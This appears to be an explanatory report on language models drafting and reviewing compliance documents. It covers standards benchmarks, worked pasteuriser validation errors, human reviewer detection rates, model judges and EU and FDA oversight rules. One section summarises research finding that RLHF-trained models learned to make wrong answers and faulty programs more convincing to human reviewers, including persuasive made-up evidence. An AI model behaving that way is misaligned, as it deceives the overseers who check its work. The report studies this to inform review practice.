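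Free access to a standard's text makes it much easier to build a reliable tool for checking compliance. *AICCE* (2026) describes a system that checks compliance with IPv6, a set of internet rules whose documents are free, by looking up the relevant passages and giving them to a language model. Its best accuracy was 99.8%. Internet rules are also unusually precise, so access to the text may explain only part of this result. Nobody has shown that a model would do as well on a paid standard if it had access only to previews and summaries.

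### From grading models to testing them

Imperial, Jones and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Standardizing Intelligence*, made an early attempt to match models to standards. Their Criticality and Compliance Capabilities Framework (C3F), published in March 2025, grades models by how well they can follow standards, and grades standards by how much harm a breach could do. They did not run any of the models. Instead, they graded 15 of them from published research:

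| Grade | Evidence required | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Training to follow instructions | 8 |
| Specialized | Expertise in a field, usually from further training | 6 |
| Advanced | Performance equal to a field's experts, with reasons for decisions | 1 |
| Adaptive | Expert performance across several fields | 0 |

Only OpenAI's o-series, a family of reasoning models, was graded Advanced. That grade rested on OpenAI's own study of how the models apply the company's safety policies, which is weak evidence about engineering or food standards. Imperial and colleagues placed DeepSeek-R1, then new, at Baseline pending published evidence for a higher grade. The grades therefore depended on what researchers had studied as well as on what the models could do.

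Imperial and colleagues rated the 34 standards by how severe the harm from an error could be and how many people it could affect. They rated 11 Minimal, 6 Moderate, 15 High and 2 Extreme. Python coding conventions were Minimal, US food-safety documentation was High, and nuclear safety standards were Extreme. For the healthcare and engineering standards, they consulted two practitioners. They argue that human oversight should be compulsory for standards rated High or Extreme.

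The framework is mainly useful as a record of early thinking. Its list of 34 standards includes style guides and checklists for medical papers but few standards that a factory would use. All but two are public, so the list reveals little about paid standards. Imperial and colleagues also note that some standards come with only two or three examples of compliant work, which makes it hard to train or test a model on them.

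No follow-up study has repeated the exercise with actual tests on the same standards, but two studies from August 2026 measured parts of the problem, one by testing models on drafting and the other on reviewing.

Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026), in *From Regulation to Implementation*, had five models draft two documents that EU law requires. One was a digital battery passport, a machine-readable record of a battery's materials. The other was a data-protection impact assessment, in which an organisation describes how it will use personal data and the risks to the people concerned. Each model wrote each document 20 times under each of four prompts that varied in detail, which gave 800 drafts.

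The passports contained nearly all the required information, but few were technically correct. Of the 400 passports, 63.2% matched the data format's basic schema, and only 13 (3.2%) passed a full validator that also checked how the elements fitted together. A reviewer checking only for required fields would have accepted nearly all of them.

Fewer passports matched the schema when the prompt was more detailed. The share was 98% with the text of the battery regulation in the prompt, but 5% with an annotated version of the regulation, a full template and further instructions. Bücheler and colleagues cut off outputs at 32,000 tokens, which may account for some of the broken files.

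The impact assessments had more omissions, probably because the law sets out four broad components but no fixed form. The drafts always covered the categories of data and the risks identified. They included mechanisms for showing compliance less than half the time on average, and some models often left out storage limits or the risk remaining after safeguards. Four of the five models were small or already old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

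For reviewing, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, planted 7,306 errors in 488 Chinese national standards, about 15 per document. They used fixed rules to create errors of structure and format, and language models to rewrite clauses for errors of meaning. A reviewer had to give the right section, category and type of error to get credit. The three best models had the following detection rates:

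| Category of error | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the document | 76% | 65% | 72% |
| Content outside the stated scope | 76% | 71% | 82% |
| Strength of wording ("shall", "should", "may") | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| References to other standards | 34% | 43% | 44% |
| Use of defined terms | 23% | 25% | 19% |
| All errors | 52% | 50% | 51% |

Human reviewers, a mix of experts and trained graduate students, found 83% of the errors in a separate sample. The models did best on faults in the document's organisation and worst on those that required comparing a clause with a definition elsewhere. They failed to diagnose a change from "shall" to "should" more than half the time.

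The strict scoring somewhat understates the models' performance, because a model got no credit for flagging the right clause if it chose a neighbouring error type. But the overall score that Wang, Yang and colleagues use is lenient on false flags, since 100 of them on a document reduce it by only 7.5%. The usual caution about planted errors also applies.

### When the draft is itself a standard

If a dairy's procedure gives a milk holding time of 12 seconds, a reviewer can catch the error by looking up the standard, which requires 15. But a committee writing a new standard may have no more authoritative text to check its draft against. If it publishes 12 seconds by mistake, every dairy that holds its milk for 12 seconds will comply, and checking their procedures against the standard won't reveal the error.

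Reviewers can still check a draft standard for form and consistency. The Chinese test compared each clause with the document's own scope, definitions and list of references, and with the national rules for drafting standards. Such a check can't determine whether 12 seconds is long enough. For that, the committee needs evidence about whether the rule achieves its purpose, such as measurements of how many harmful bacteria survive 12 seconds at 72 °C.

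Some rules state their purpose, which gives reviewers something to test a draft against. The US milk rule also permits any process that FDA recognises as equally effective at destroying dangerous microbes. The 1995 UK schedule required pasteurised milk to test negative for phosphatase, an enzyme in raw milk that adequate heating destroys. If milk heated at the draft's time and temperature failed such a test, those values would be wrong even if the draft were internally consistent.

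ISO and IEC allow some use of AI in drafting. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, announced their current joint guidance on 29 June 2026. IEC (2024) had issued its own guidance in October 2024. The permitted uses depend on who supplies the tool:

| Use | Tool chosen by the individual | Tool licensed by a national member | Tool licensed by ISO or IEC |
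|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming and research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Editing, correcting or formatting draft text | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Translating draft text to aid understanding | No | Maybe | Yes |

"Maybe" means that the answer may depend on pilot projects and later decisions. Committee members must not use AI as a substitute for attending, participating or making decisions, and they must verify what a model produces. The guidance includes no method for verifying it and no instruction to mark the clauses that a model wrote. A later reviewer may therefore not know whether a limit came from an expert or a model.

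The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't appear to have a comparable rule for drafting standards with AI. ANSI's notice lists a NIST speaker at a July 2026 session on how standards bodies use AI and other methods to work faster.

### Validation at the wrong flow rate

A procedure can quote the right standard accurately and still rely on inadequate validation. The following example is invented, but the equipment is typical.

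The Alabama Administrative Code describes how a continuous pasteuriser works. A timing pump pushes milk through a heater and then through a holding tube, where it must stay for at least 15 seconds. The pump speed and the tube's dimensions largely determine how long it stays. At the end of the tube, the milk passes a thermometer and reaches a flow-diversion device, a valve that lets it continue only if it is hot enough.

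Suppose that a dairy has a holding tube with a volume of 25 litres. The average holding time is:

Holding time in seconds = tube volume in litres ÷ flow in litres per hour × 3,600

The dairy normally runs at 5,000 litres per hour, and a model writes a validation plan with three runs at that flow. Each run gives 18.0 seconds, comfortably more than the rule requires, so the process passes. But the pump can reach 6,500 litres per hour:

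| Flow | Average holding time | At least 15 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 L/h (normal) | 18.0 s | Yes |
| 6,000 L/h | 15.0 s | Just |
| 6,500 L/h (pump maximum) | 13.8 s | No |

If an operator runs the pump faster to catch up after a stoppage, the milk spends too little time in the tube. As with the soup tested on a quiet morning, the measurements are accurate but were not taken under the hardest conditions. The plan should have included a run at the fastest flow the equipment allows.

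Even the calculation above overstates the holding time, because it assumes all the milk moves at the same speed. Milk in the middle of a pipe moves faster than milk near the wall. If the fastest milk travels 20% faster than average, a typical figure for turbulent flow, it spends 15.0 seconds in the tube at the normal flow rate, which leaves no margin. Since the rule covers every particle of milk, the dairy has to measure the holding time of the fastest milk.

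Regulated dairies have safeguards against this error. Under the Alabama Administrative Code, if someone breaks a regulatory seal on the equipment, a health officer or qualified employee must test the equipment before resealing it. A pasteuriser that fails a test can't run until someone has corrected the cause and the responsible official has verified the result. The required tests include flow rate, temperature accuracy and the diversion valve, according to an equipment specialist quoted in the trade magazine Dairy Foods. Many industrial processes have no outside inspector to check and seal the machine, so the validation plan may be the only safeguard.

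The thermometer can introduce a second error. If its calibration record shows that it may read up to 0.5 °C high, the milk may be at only 71.5 °C when the display shows 72.0 °C. That is too cold even if the dairy uses the Fahrenheit figure in the US rule, since 161 °F is 71.7 °C before rounding. To be sure of 72.0 °C, the dairy has to set the valve to divert milk whenever the display shows less than 72.5 °C.

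The rule's figure of 72.0 °C applies to the temperature of the milk, but the operator sees only the displayed temperature, which may differ. A model could easily copy the figure from the rule and write "send the milk forward at 72.0 °C".

### Specification limits used as control limits

Process control needs two kinds of limit. A specification limit is the boundary set by a requirement, here 72.0 °C. A control limit comes from the normal variation of the process. A reading beyond the control limit suggests that something has changed, even if the product is still acceptable.

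Engineers usually place control limits three standard deviations either side of the mean. Suppose that in normal running the dairy's temperature readings have a mean of 74.0 °C and a standard deviation of 0.3 °C:

Lower control limit = 74.0 − 3 × 0.3 = 73.1 °C

Upper control limit = 74.0 + 3 × 0.3 = 74.9 °C

If the readings follow a normal distribution, about 99.7% of them fall between these limits while the process is stable. The other 0.3% are false alarms. With one reading a minute, the operator would get a false alarm about every six hours.

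Now suppose that deposits build up in the heater and the mean drifts down to 73.0 °C. The dairy wants to know about this before any milk is underheated. A procedure that uses the specification limit as its only alarm gives almost no warning:

| Lower alarm limit | Readings below it after the drift | Average wait for an alarm, at one reading a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 73.1 °C (control limit) | 63% | Under 2 minutes |
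| 72.0 °C (specification limit) | 0.04% | About 39 hours |

The waiting times assume that each reading is independent of the last. In practice, readings a minute apart tend to be similar, so the waits could be longer, but the gap between the two limits would remain large.

If the thermometer also reads 0.5 °C high, the drift breaches the rule, because the milk is below 72.0 °C whenever the display shows less than 72.5 °C. This happens in about 4.8% of readings. An alarm set at a displayed 72.0 °C would catch fewer than 1% of these, and a diversion valve with the same setting would let the rest of the underheated milk through.

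A dairy plan printed in Meat-Milk, a Romanian trade publication, shows how to keep the two limits apart. It sets an alert limit of 94 °C and a critical limit of 92 °C, both with a holding time of 30 seconds, so the operator has 2 °C in which to act before the milk fails. If the milk does fail, the plan's response is to test it in the laboratory and pasteurise it again.

The reverse mistake, treating the control limits as specification limits, is wasteful but not dangerous. The dairy would reject milk at 73.0 °C even though it meets the rule.

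### The faulty procedure and its correction

The faulty lines below are the kind that a model might write from the regulation and a short description of the plant. The corrected lines need information from other places:

| Faulty text | Corrected text | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| This procedure applies to all milk products. | This procedure applies only to unsweetened milk with less than 10% fat. | The note on fat and sweeteners in the regulation, any state additions, and the dairy's list of products |
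| Validate the holding time in three runs at 5,000 L/h. It must be at least 15 seconds. | Validate the holding time at the highest speed the pump can reach. The fastest milk must take at least 15 seconds. If it does not, lower the pump's maximum speed, seal it and repeat the test. | The pump's top speed, the way milk flows in a pipe, and the meaning of "every particle" |
| Send milk forward when the display shows 72.0 °C or more. | Divert milk whenever the display shows less than 72.5 °C. | The thermometer's calibration record |
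| Investigate any reading below 72.0 °C. | Investigate any reading below 73.1 °C or above 74.9 °C, even if the milk meets the requirement. | Readings from a period of stable running, and the difference between control and specification limits |

A model given only the regulation can partly correct the first line by using the note on fat and sweeteners. It can't work out the pump's top speed, the thermometer's error or the spread of the readings, because these differ from plant to plant. A careful draft would include a request for these values or leave marked blanks.

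Comparing the draft with the regulation would not reliably expose the last three errors, because those lines use the regulation's figures of 72 °C and 15 seconds. The corrected figures of 72.5, 73.1 and 74.9 °C don't appear in the regulation, so a reviewer who didn't know the plant might take them for mistakes and change them back.

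## What human reviewers miss in a finished document

An engineer or a quality manager usually reads and signs a model's draft. This is an output-only review, since the reviewer sees the finished text but not the model's reasoning or how uncertain it was about each value. In studies of similar tasks, readers caught from about a fifth to more than four fifths of the errors, and much of that variation seems to depend on what they had to know to recognize each error.

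### The steps of a review

Suppose a draft tells a US dairy to heat its chocolate milk to 72 °C instead of the required 75 °C. To catch the error, a reviewer has to:

1. recall that sweetened milk needs a higher temperature
2. find the step that sets the temperature
3. compare the figure in that step with the rule.

A reviewer who fails at any of the three steps will miss the error. With a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, a reviewer would catch it only 73% of the time.

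Reviewers also have to judge whether an apparent omission is real. If they look for an instruction to record the temperature and don't find it, they have to decide whether it is missing or in another document.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how much harder errors are to catch when the reader has to apply a rule. They asked 2,784 US crowdworkers to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure supposedly from an AI, and judged whether each figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, basing the errors on the kinds language models had made on the same task.

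| Error in the suggested figure | What the worker had to do | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled number, such as a confused digit | Compare two numbers | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | Find the right cell, then compare | About 77% |
| Number that didn't meet the definition of what counts | Apply a rule | 31% |

The rules were printed at the bottom of every screen, so the workers didn't have to remember them, only notice when one applied. The same difficulty caused false alarms. One suggested figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly.

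These rates come from non-experts and only seven of the ten tables. Four of those seven contained an error, so the 31% may partly reflect one hard table. The 82% is probably too high for procedures, because the workers had the source table right above the suggested figure, while a reviewer who doesn't open the standard has nothing to compare a digit with.

The nearest figure for omissions comes from medical journals. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. These deficiencies are mostly things that a paper should have stated but didn't, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. A 2026 review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, *For the record*, also concludes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

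### How good prose hides errors

Most reviewers read some lines more carefully than others. They slow down when something looks off, such as a misspelt term, a unit that changes halfway through or a step that contradicts the one before it. These signs are useful in an inexperienced colleague's draft because people tend to write badly about things they don't understand. But a language model's wrong steps read as smoothly as its right ones. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, an opinion article for the drug industry, describes such a system as "confidently wrong in the same register it is confidently right".

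The timings Beck and colleagues recorded fit this account. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on screens with a correct one, so they did not slow down for the wrong figures. Chang and colleagues, who built the how-to test, also found that human annotators sometimes overlooked critical failures in coherent text.

Readability can also improve without any gain in accuracy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals rated ten replies to patients by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. They rated the model's replies significantly higher for readability and empathy, but not for accuracy. With only 20 replies, the study could have missed a modest difference in accuracy.

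Some training methods make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences through a reward model. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the outputs were right.

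| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' performance on the tasks. On the questions, readers chose between two answers, and after the model's training they did worse than chance on its mistakes. The students tried at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

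Wen and colleagues looked at why the reviewers failed. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. After training, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence was more persuasive. Its faulty programs also contained fewer of the common mistakes that the students looked for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its errors were easy to find.

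When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often, so rewarding what looked right had caused the problem. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and reviewers had three minutes per question and ten per program, so the percentages don't apply to current models or to an unhurried review. But an engineer who checks a procedure mainly for contradictions and odd-looking values is relying on cues that this kind of training can remove.

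### What experts miss in human writing

Experts also miss many errors in documents that people wrote. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review, describes the largest of the planted-error studies, in which Schroter and colleagues altered three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the journal BMJ. Each paper contained nine major errors and five minor ones, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each. On average, they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the major errors, or roughly 30%.

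An earlier experiment had a similar result. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

Reviewers can do much better, as the 83% detection rate in the study of Chinese national standards shows. Their task was closer to checking a procedure than medical peer review is, since they compared a technical document with written rules. They also had a list of error types to choose from, whereas a journal reviewer has to work out what could be wrong with a study. The density of planted errors may have helped too, because people search harder when they keep finding errors.

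Dictated medical notes are another case where conditions favour the reviewer. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A person checking a dictated note can usually compare it with a recording or their own memory of what they said, either of which can reveal that the software wrote "15 mg" for "50 mg". An engineer reviewing a generated procedure may have nothing similar to check a torque value against, because nobody had worked out the right one before the model wrote the procedure.

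### When reviewers know that an AI wrote it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. People can also show the opposite, algorithm aversion, and distrust a machine after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person would. Telling reviewers that a model wrote the draft could therefore make them less careful or more careful.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how the label on a suggested mark affects teachers. According to the online magazine Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers working in Greece each saw a student's answers to an exercise in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. The 5 was harsh for students who had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, and generous for those who had one right and deserved a 2.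 The teachers then gave their own mark.

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI gave marks that were on average 22% further from the fair mark than those of teachers who believed it came from a colleague. Both groups saw the same student work and the same suggested mark of 5, so the label alone caused the difference.

The headline of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is broader than this result, because the 22% applies only to harsh marks. In compliance work, the dangerous errors are mostly generous ones, such as allowing soup four hours to cool when the code allows two. The teachers were qualified and judging work in their own field, so the experiment is closer to a quality unit's review than a test on crowdworkers would be. But they had only one number to correct, and the evidence against it was on the same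 page.

In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptical workers did. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, but were still more accurate overall. Something else about the sceptics may explain part of the gap, because fewer than half of the workers had answered the questions about their attitudes and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. The experiment also can't show whether labelling the figures as AI-generated mattered, because the researchers told every worker that they came from an AI.

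First impressions mattered less than Beck and colleagues had expected. Half of the workers began with three wrong figures and half with three correct ones, but both groups performed about equally well on the rest. Early errors apparently did not make people more vigilant, at least within ten tables. Reviewers might still become less attentive after months of mostly good drafts, but an experiment this short can't measure that.

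Careful reviewers can miss some errors because they only show up as a pattern across many documents. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, describes a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations from its procedures. The quality team approved every rating because each one looked reasonable. A periodic review then found that one site's deviations never scored above medium, though some should have been rated high risk. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and looked for words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging. Bhandari doesn't name the client, so nobody can check the account, but the mechanism is plausible, and a drafting model could similarly repeat a wrong assumption across a whole set of procedures.

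### What regulators ask of reviewers

In its letter, FDA told Purolea that an authorised person in its quality unit had to review and clear any AI output. The quality unit is the department that approves or rejects a drug maker's procedures and specifications. As Drapeau notes, FDA cited section 211.22(c) of its manufacturing rules, which gave the quality unit that duty long before language models existed. The section assigns responsibility for the review but sets no minimum time for it and no maximum share of errors that a reviewer may miss.

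Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), a law firm's note about evidence in drug development, describes the legal backstop as review by a qualified person who can independently assess whether AI output is accurate and complete. To assess a limit independently, the reviewer needs a source for it other than the draft. To assess completeness, they need a list of what the draft should contain. Reading the document closely and finding nothing odd would not meet either requirement.

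European regulators plan to add an annex on AI, Annex 22, to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, has published the consultation draft as *Annex 22*. The draft says that language models should not be used in "critical GMP applications", which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, qualified staff must make sure that the output is suitable.

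The draft does not say whether writing a procedure is a critical application. A master production record directly affects the product, which suggests that writing one is critical. A company could reply that the model only supplied a first version, which affects nothing until a person approves it. Under that argument, whether the use is safe enough to permit depends on the quality of the human review.

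For other AI models, the draft lets a company do less testing if a person makes the final decision, but the company then has to monitor that person's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Depending on the risk, the person may have to review every output. Another clause requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. To apply this clause, a company has to know how many errors its staff make now, and Drapeau writes that most organisations have never measured this.

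The restriction on language models may not last. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to consider whether guardrails could make generative AI acceptable in medicines manufacturing. Its questions for experts, listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, covered what human oversight would still be necessary, whether that oversight would be sufficient, and areas where deficiencies are hard to detect but could seriously harm patients.

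EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the expected publication date. In early November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft.

### Whether a qualified reviewer is enough

Someone might reply to all this that companies have always relied on qualified reviewers, and that AI drafts need nothing more. The measured detection rates make it possible to test that claim. Suppose a draft contains five errors and a reviewer has the same chance of catching each one:

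| Detection rate | Where reviewers achieved it | Errors left, on average | Chance of catching all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | Planted errors in Chinese national standards | 0.9 | 39% |
| 77% | Figures from the wrong year or category | 1.2 | 27% |
| 31% | Figures that broke a rule | 3.5 | 0.3% |
| 29% | Major errors in medical papers | 3.6 | 0.2% |

Even at the best of these rates, the signed document would contain at least one of the five errors about 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching all five, the reviewer would need a detection rate of about 99%.

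More reviewers would help, but only so much, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Three engineers who don't know the rule on sweetened milk, for example, will all approve 72 °C. Even if their misses were unrelated and each reviewer had a 29% chance of finding an error, three reviewers would find only 64% of errors, and it would take seven to find 90%.

None of these studies followed a quality unit through its normal work. A process engineer who has run a pasteuriser for ten years knows its top speed and which thermometer reads high, and may find errors that no outsider could. Later trial runs and product tests also catch some of what reviewers miss. But the studies don't support the assumption that a qualification is enough, since the BMJ reviewers and the Greek teachers were working in their own fields. Reviewers did best when they had a source or a set of rules to compare the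 document with.

### Remedies that researchers have measured

Several obvious remedies have done little in experiments. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* reports that training and mentoring schemes for medical peer reviewers had little impact, and that some reviewers' performance declined over time. Beck and colleagues offered half of the crowdworkers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but the bonus didn't improve accuracy. It was small and few could win it, but the researchers also suspect that the workers were already doing their best.

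Requiring reviewers to supply the right value can make them miss more errors. Beck and colleagues required half of the workers to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and time spent. The requirement is a poor fit for safety-critical procedures, where a missed error usually does more harm than a false alarm. A form that lets reviewers flag a doubtful torque value for someone else to look up avoids the extra work that discouraged these workers from rejecting figures.

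Checklists address omissions by listing the requirements so that reviewers don't have to remember them, but the evidence for them in peer review is modest. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports on a trial in which papers received an additional review based on reporting guidelines, which are lists of what a paper should include. The results suggested a small improvement in the papers, but were not conclusive. A checklist also can't help with a requirement it leaves out. The crowdworkers missed most of the rule-based errors even with the rules on screen, so each item probably needs to ask a specific question, such as "Is the product sweetened?", instead of restating the rule.

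Seeding a draft with errors is mainly a way to measure how well reviewers find them. Someone plants known errors, gives the draft to a reviewer who doesn't know where they are, and removes any that remain before the document goes into use. Drapeau proposes testing whether reviewers can spot a fabricated reference, an unsupported causal claim or an altered fact under realistic time pressure, and repeating the test whenever the model, its version or the task changes. He presents no results, but such a test would give a company the record of reviewer performance that the draft Annex 22 calls for.

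The counts can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose a quality manager plants 20 errors, and the reviewer finds 12 of them along with 6 real ones:

Detection rate = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

Estimated real errors = 6 ÷ 0.60 = 10

About four real errors would then remain in the draft. With only 20 planted errors, however, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so a company would have to pool the results of many reviews. Some of the planted errors should also be deletions, because a test with only wrong digits would not measure how well reviewers notice missing steps.

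## What a second model finds in a finished document

A company that drafts procedures with one language model can use another, called a model judge, to check them. Chang and colleagues put the cost of judging 7,000 short procedures with GPT-5 at about $15. Judges agree with people fairly well when they can compare a draft with a correct version. Without one, the judges in the largest relevant test either raised a great many false alarms or missed many errors. Judges do worst on omissions, and they tend to make the same mistakes as other models, probably including the one that wrote the draft.

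### How a model judge works

A judge's prompt contains the document, an explanation of what counts as a fault, and often worked examples. The judge replies with a yes or no, a score, or a list of faults. Most judges are general-purpose models that assess a whole document, unlike verifiers trained to check single steps.

Judges differ most importantly in whether their prompt includes a reference, a version of the document known to be correct. If a judge gets an approved version of the soup-cooling sheet along with the one it is checking, it only has to find the differences and decide which ones matter. Without the approved version, it has to rely on its training for the food code's limit of two hours for the soup to reach 21 °C.

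In the how-to test by Chang and colleagues, the judge's prompt contains the goal, a reference procedure that achieves it, and the procedure to be judged. The judge must explain its reasoning and list every critical failure, with the numbers of the steps involved. It must also rely as little as possible on outside knowledge, so a mistake in the reference can lead to a wrong verdict.

Some of the prompt's worked examples show differences the judge should accept. In one, a procedure for packing a parcel leaves out the step of removing old labels from the box. Under the prompt, this is acceptable because the reader can assume the box is new. That is reasonable for household advice, but in an industrial plant an unstated assumption like this may be the error someone needs to find. A company adapting the prompt for compliance work would have to rewrite such examples.

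### Judging with a reference

To test their judge against people, Chang and colleagues had three paid annotators read 200 generated procedures alongside the references and list the critical failures. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how far the annotators agreed. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

People found the task difficult. In pilots with 300 annotations, agreement was low (alpha 0.273) because many annotators either flagged every departure from the reference or overlooked obvious failures. Alpha rose to 0.593 after the researchers improved the training, added examples and used a short test to choose the three best annotators. That figure measures agreement only on whether a procedure had a critical failure. When the annotators also had to agree on where the first failure was, alpha was 0.307. A pass or fail for the whole document is therefore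 more reliable than a finding about a particular step, but an engineer needs the step-level finding to correct the document.

GPT-5 gave the same verdict as the majority of annotators on 83.0% of the procedures, the best result of the five large models tested. The annotators agreed with one another's verdicts slightly more often, 84.7% to 88.5% of the time.

GPT-5 failed 83.7% of the procedures that the annotators had failed and 17.6% of those they had passed. If 10 procedures in a batch of 100 had a critical failure, a judge with these rates would correctly flag about 8 procedures and wrongly flag about 16, for a precision of 35%.

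These results may not carry over to plant procedures. The researchers left out items that needed specialist knowledge, which would exclude most industrial work. A company also rarely has a correct version when it asks a model to write a new procedure. It is more likely to have one when translating or reformatting an existing procedure.

The judge's bias towards longer answers also appears outside reinforcement learning. In early experiments, rewording a procedure at greater length could raise its score even when the content stayed the same. Chang and colleagues later compared procedures from seven models, controlling for topic, number of steps and number of resources. Each extra percentage point of length relative to the reference was associated with 1.5% higher odds of a clean verdict. At that rate, a procedure 20% longer than another would have about 1.35 times the odds of passing. Some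 of the longer procedures may have deserved to pass because they contained more of the necessary detail.

### Judging without a reference

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested models on text from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international standard with 5,381 definitions of software and systems engineering terms. They wrote a program that made a false version of each definition, usually by deleting one qualifying phrase. For example, it removed "of a neural network" from the definition of "hyperparameter", leaving "variable used to define the structure and how it is trained". Where no phrase was suitable, the program swapped key words for related ones, such as "source" for "target".

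After dropping definitions too short to falsify, Ejaz and colleagues had 4,618 true definitions and 4,618 false ones. Of the false definitions, 2,678 had a missing phrase and 1,940 had swapped terms. They showed each model one definition at a time and asked whether it was correct, with an explanation. The prompt did not include the standard's text.

They expected the models to recognise true definitions from training and to be too lenient with false ones. Five of the six did the opposite:

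| Model | False: phrase removed, caught | False: term swapped, caught | All false definitions caught | True definitions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 94.4% | 98.7% | 96.2% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 93.9% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 98.3% | 94.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.6% | 95.5% | 92.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 87.2% | 96.0% | 89.6% | 67.1% |
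| Claude Opus 4.6 (with reasoning) | 48.4% | 83.2% | 63.0% | 25.4% |

GPT-5.2 without reasoning had the highest detection rate, but only because it rejected almost everything. A fairer measure is the share of false definitions a model rejected minus the share of true definitions it rejected. Opus 4.6 had the lowest detection rate but was the best at telling true definitions from false ones, with a difference of 37.6 percentage points. The difference for GPT-5.2 without reasoning was 12.5 points.

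Ejaz and colleagues read a sample of the explanations to see why the models rejected so many true definitions. The model had misread the definition or reported a fault that didn't exist in 86% of the sampled cases from GPT-5.2 without reasoning and 98% of those from Gemini.

By contrast, in 62% of the sampled rejections from GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the criticism was accurate but went beyond what the standard requires. This may be partly because the researchers asked whether a definition was "correct" without naming the standard or saying how complete a definition had to be. They tried only one wording of the prompt.

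The false definitions may also include some adequate ones, because a program chose which phrase to delete. Ejaz and colleagues say that people would also find some of the deletions hard to spot, but they did not test engineers on the same items. Opus 4.6 might have looked better in such a comparison, because it often noticed the missing detail but judged the definition acceptable without it.

### What the false alarms cost

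Suppose that 200 requirements apply to a procedure and the draft breaks 10 of them. A judge checks each requirement in turn, with the same error rates as in the test on definitions:

| | GPT-5.2 without reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Broken requirements flagged | 9.6 of 10 | 6.3 of 10 |
| Met requirements flagged | 159 of 190 | 48 of 190 |
| Precision | 5.7% | 11.5% |
| Time to follow up the flags, at 5 minutes each | 14 hours | 4.5 hours |

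An engineer who picked requirements at random would find a broken one 5% of the time, so a flag from GPT-5.2 is worth very little. Checking all 200 requirements without a judge would take just under 17 hours. GPT-5.2 would save the engineer less than three of those hours. Opus 4.6 would save about 12 but miss nearly four of the ten breaches.

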